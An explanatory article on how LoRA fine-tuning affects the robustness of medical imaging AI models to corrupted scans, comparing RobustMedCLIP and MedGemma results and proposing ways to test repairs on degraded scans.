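Imam and colleagues made RobustMedCLIP by fine-tuning BiomedCLIP with LoRA. They trained about 1% of the parameters, using at most 10% of each dataset's clean training images and no corrupted images. They tested the model on seven generic corruptions. *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, reports that training took under two hours and that the model closes the gap between robustness and accuracy.

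Cui and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They used LoRA to train MedGemma to draw a box around a named structure, and its accuracy fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on degraded ones. The table compares these results and gives the drop in percentage points.

| Model and task | Clean | Degraded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, blood cells | 8.60% | 8.28% | 0.32 |
| RobustMedCLIP, blood cells | 80.05% | 42.73% | 37.32 |
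| BiomedCLIP, chest X-ray (MedMNIST-C) | 52.56% | 41.19% | 11.37 |
| RobustMedCLIP, chest X-ray (MedMNIST-C) | 87.02% | 67.96% | 19.06 |
| MedGemma with LoRA, drawing boxes | 65.4% | 22.3% | 43.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5 with LoRA, drawing boxes | 69.2% | 29.0% | 40.2 |

On blood cells, LoRA made BiomedCLIP five times as accurate on corrupted images, but it also increased the drop in accuracy caused by corruption more than a hundredfold. Without LoRA, the model's accuracy had little room to fall because it was already below the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight cell types.

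Imam and colleagues call the tuned model more robust because of how they measure robustness. Their main score, the mean corruption error, divides a model's error rate on corrupted images by that of the general-purpose model CLIP, then averages over the corruptions. Tuning lowered it from 112.4% to 70.1% for blood cells. The score doesn't subtract the error on clean images, so it improves whenever a model gets better at the task overall, even if its accuracy now drops far more when images are corrupted.

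So the two findings are compatible. LoRA training on clean images also raised accuracy on degraded images, but by less than on clean ones. The same may be true of MedGemma. Cui and colleagues don't report how well it drew boxes before training, but general-purpose models without training scored between 0% and 10%, so 22.3% could well be an improvement.

Drawing boxes also requires precision. A box counts as correct only if its IoU with the reference box is at least 0.5. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and high, a shift of 20 pixels to the side and 20 down reduces the IoU to 0.47, which counts as wrong. A diagnosis could still be correct after a much larger disturbance.

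Cui and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any VLM, so only their segmentation results can help in choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Segmentation networks lost an average of 0.048 in IoU when trained with LoRA, compared with 0.025 after full fine-tuning. Most of the gap comes from SAM-Med2D, which lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning under generic corruptions. The other network, MedSAM, lost 0.025 and 0.021. On brain scans with MRI artifacts, SAM-Med2D lost almost the same amount with LoRA (0.016) as with full fine-tuning (0.017).

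The LoRA versions also did worse on clean images. On brain MRI, MedSAM reached an IoU of 0.762 with LoRA and 0.878 with full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for all the segmentation training, and LoRA often needs a higher one than full fine-tuning, so the LoRA networks may have learned too little. The comparison is moderate evidence for preferring full fine-tuning in segmentation, but hardly any evidence about which method suits a VLM that answers questions.

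RobustMedCLIP did worse than BiomedCLIP on corrupted images in 2 of the 10 datasets, one of breast ultrasound and one of retinal photographs. On the chest X-rays in the table, it scored 40.83% under Gaussian noise and 37.79% under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. A model that called all of those X-rays normal would score 37.5%. None of the 10 datasets contains MRI or CT images.

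The obvious next step is to fine-tune models on a mix of clean images and images with simulated scanner artifacts. But if an artifact hides a lesion and the training answer still names it, the model learns to report findings that aren't visible in the image. The training answer for such an image should be that the scan is unreadable.

### Checking a repair

A repair that helps on degraded scans can still make a system worse overall. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans have artifacts, and a repair raises accuracy on them by 5 points but lowers it by 1 point on the rest. Overall accuracy changes by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 points. The tester therefore has to measure accuracy on clean scans with the repair switched on, and detecting a one-point loss can take thousands of questions. If there is a loss, the hospital can apply the repair only to scans that a quality check flags, and test the check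 and the repair together.

Extra training can improve a model even without degraded images. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, retraining the readout on clean and corrupted images raised the score from 58.82 to 59.67. The same amount of training on clean images alone raised it to 59.35, more than half of the gain. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on simulated artifacts should therefore train a second copy on clean images for the same number of steps, and attribute only the difference in score to the artifacts.

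The next check is to test the model on artifacts it was not tuned on. For example, a tester could tune a model on MRI motion and low-dose CT, then test it on ghosting and metal streaks. MedQ-Deg, which has 18 types of degradation, is a convenient source. The tester could also simulate one of the trained artifacts with different software, because a model can learn the quirks of a simulator. Images from one patient should never appear in both training and testing.

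Testing on real degraded scans is the hardest check to arrange and the most important. Safari, Eidex and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction*, found that methods for removing motion artifacts generalize poorly and depend on paired images, which are scarce, so researchers often simulate them. They also cite an estimate that 15% to 20% of neurological imaging exams need a repeat scan, so a hospital could collect real pairs fairly quickly.

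The tester then runs the model on the bad scan, its repaired version and the good repeat. Besides measuring accuracy, the tester should count the lesions that the repair recovers, those it removes and those that appear only after the repair. A radiologist should check every lesion in the last group against the repeat scan, because a false lesion could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.
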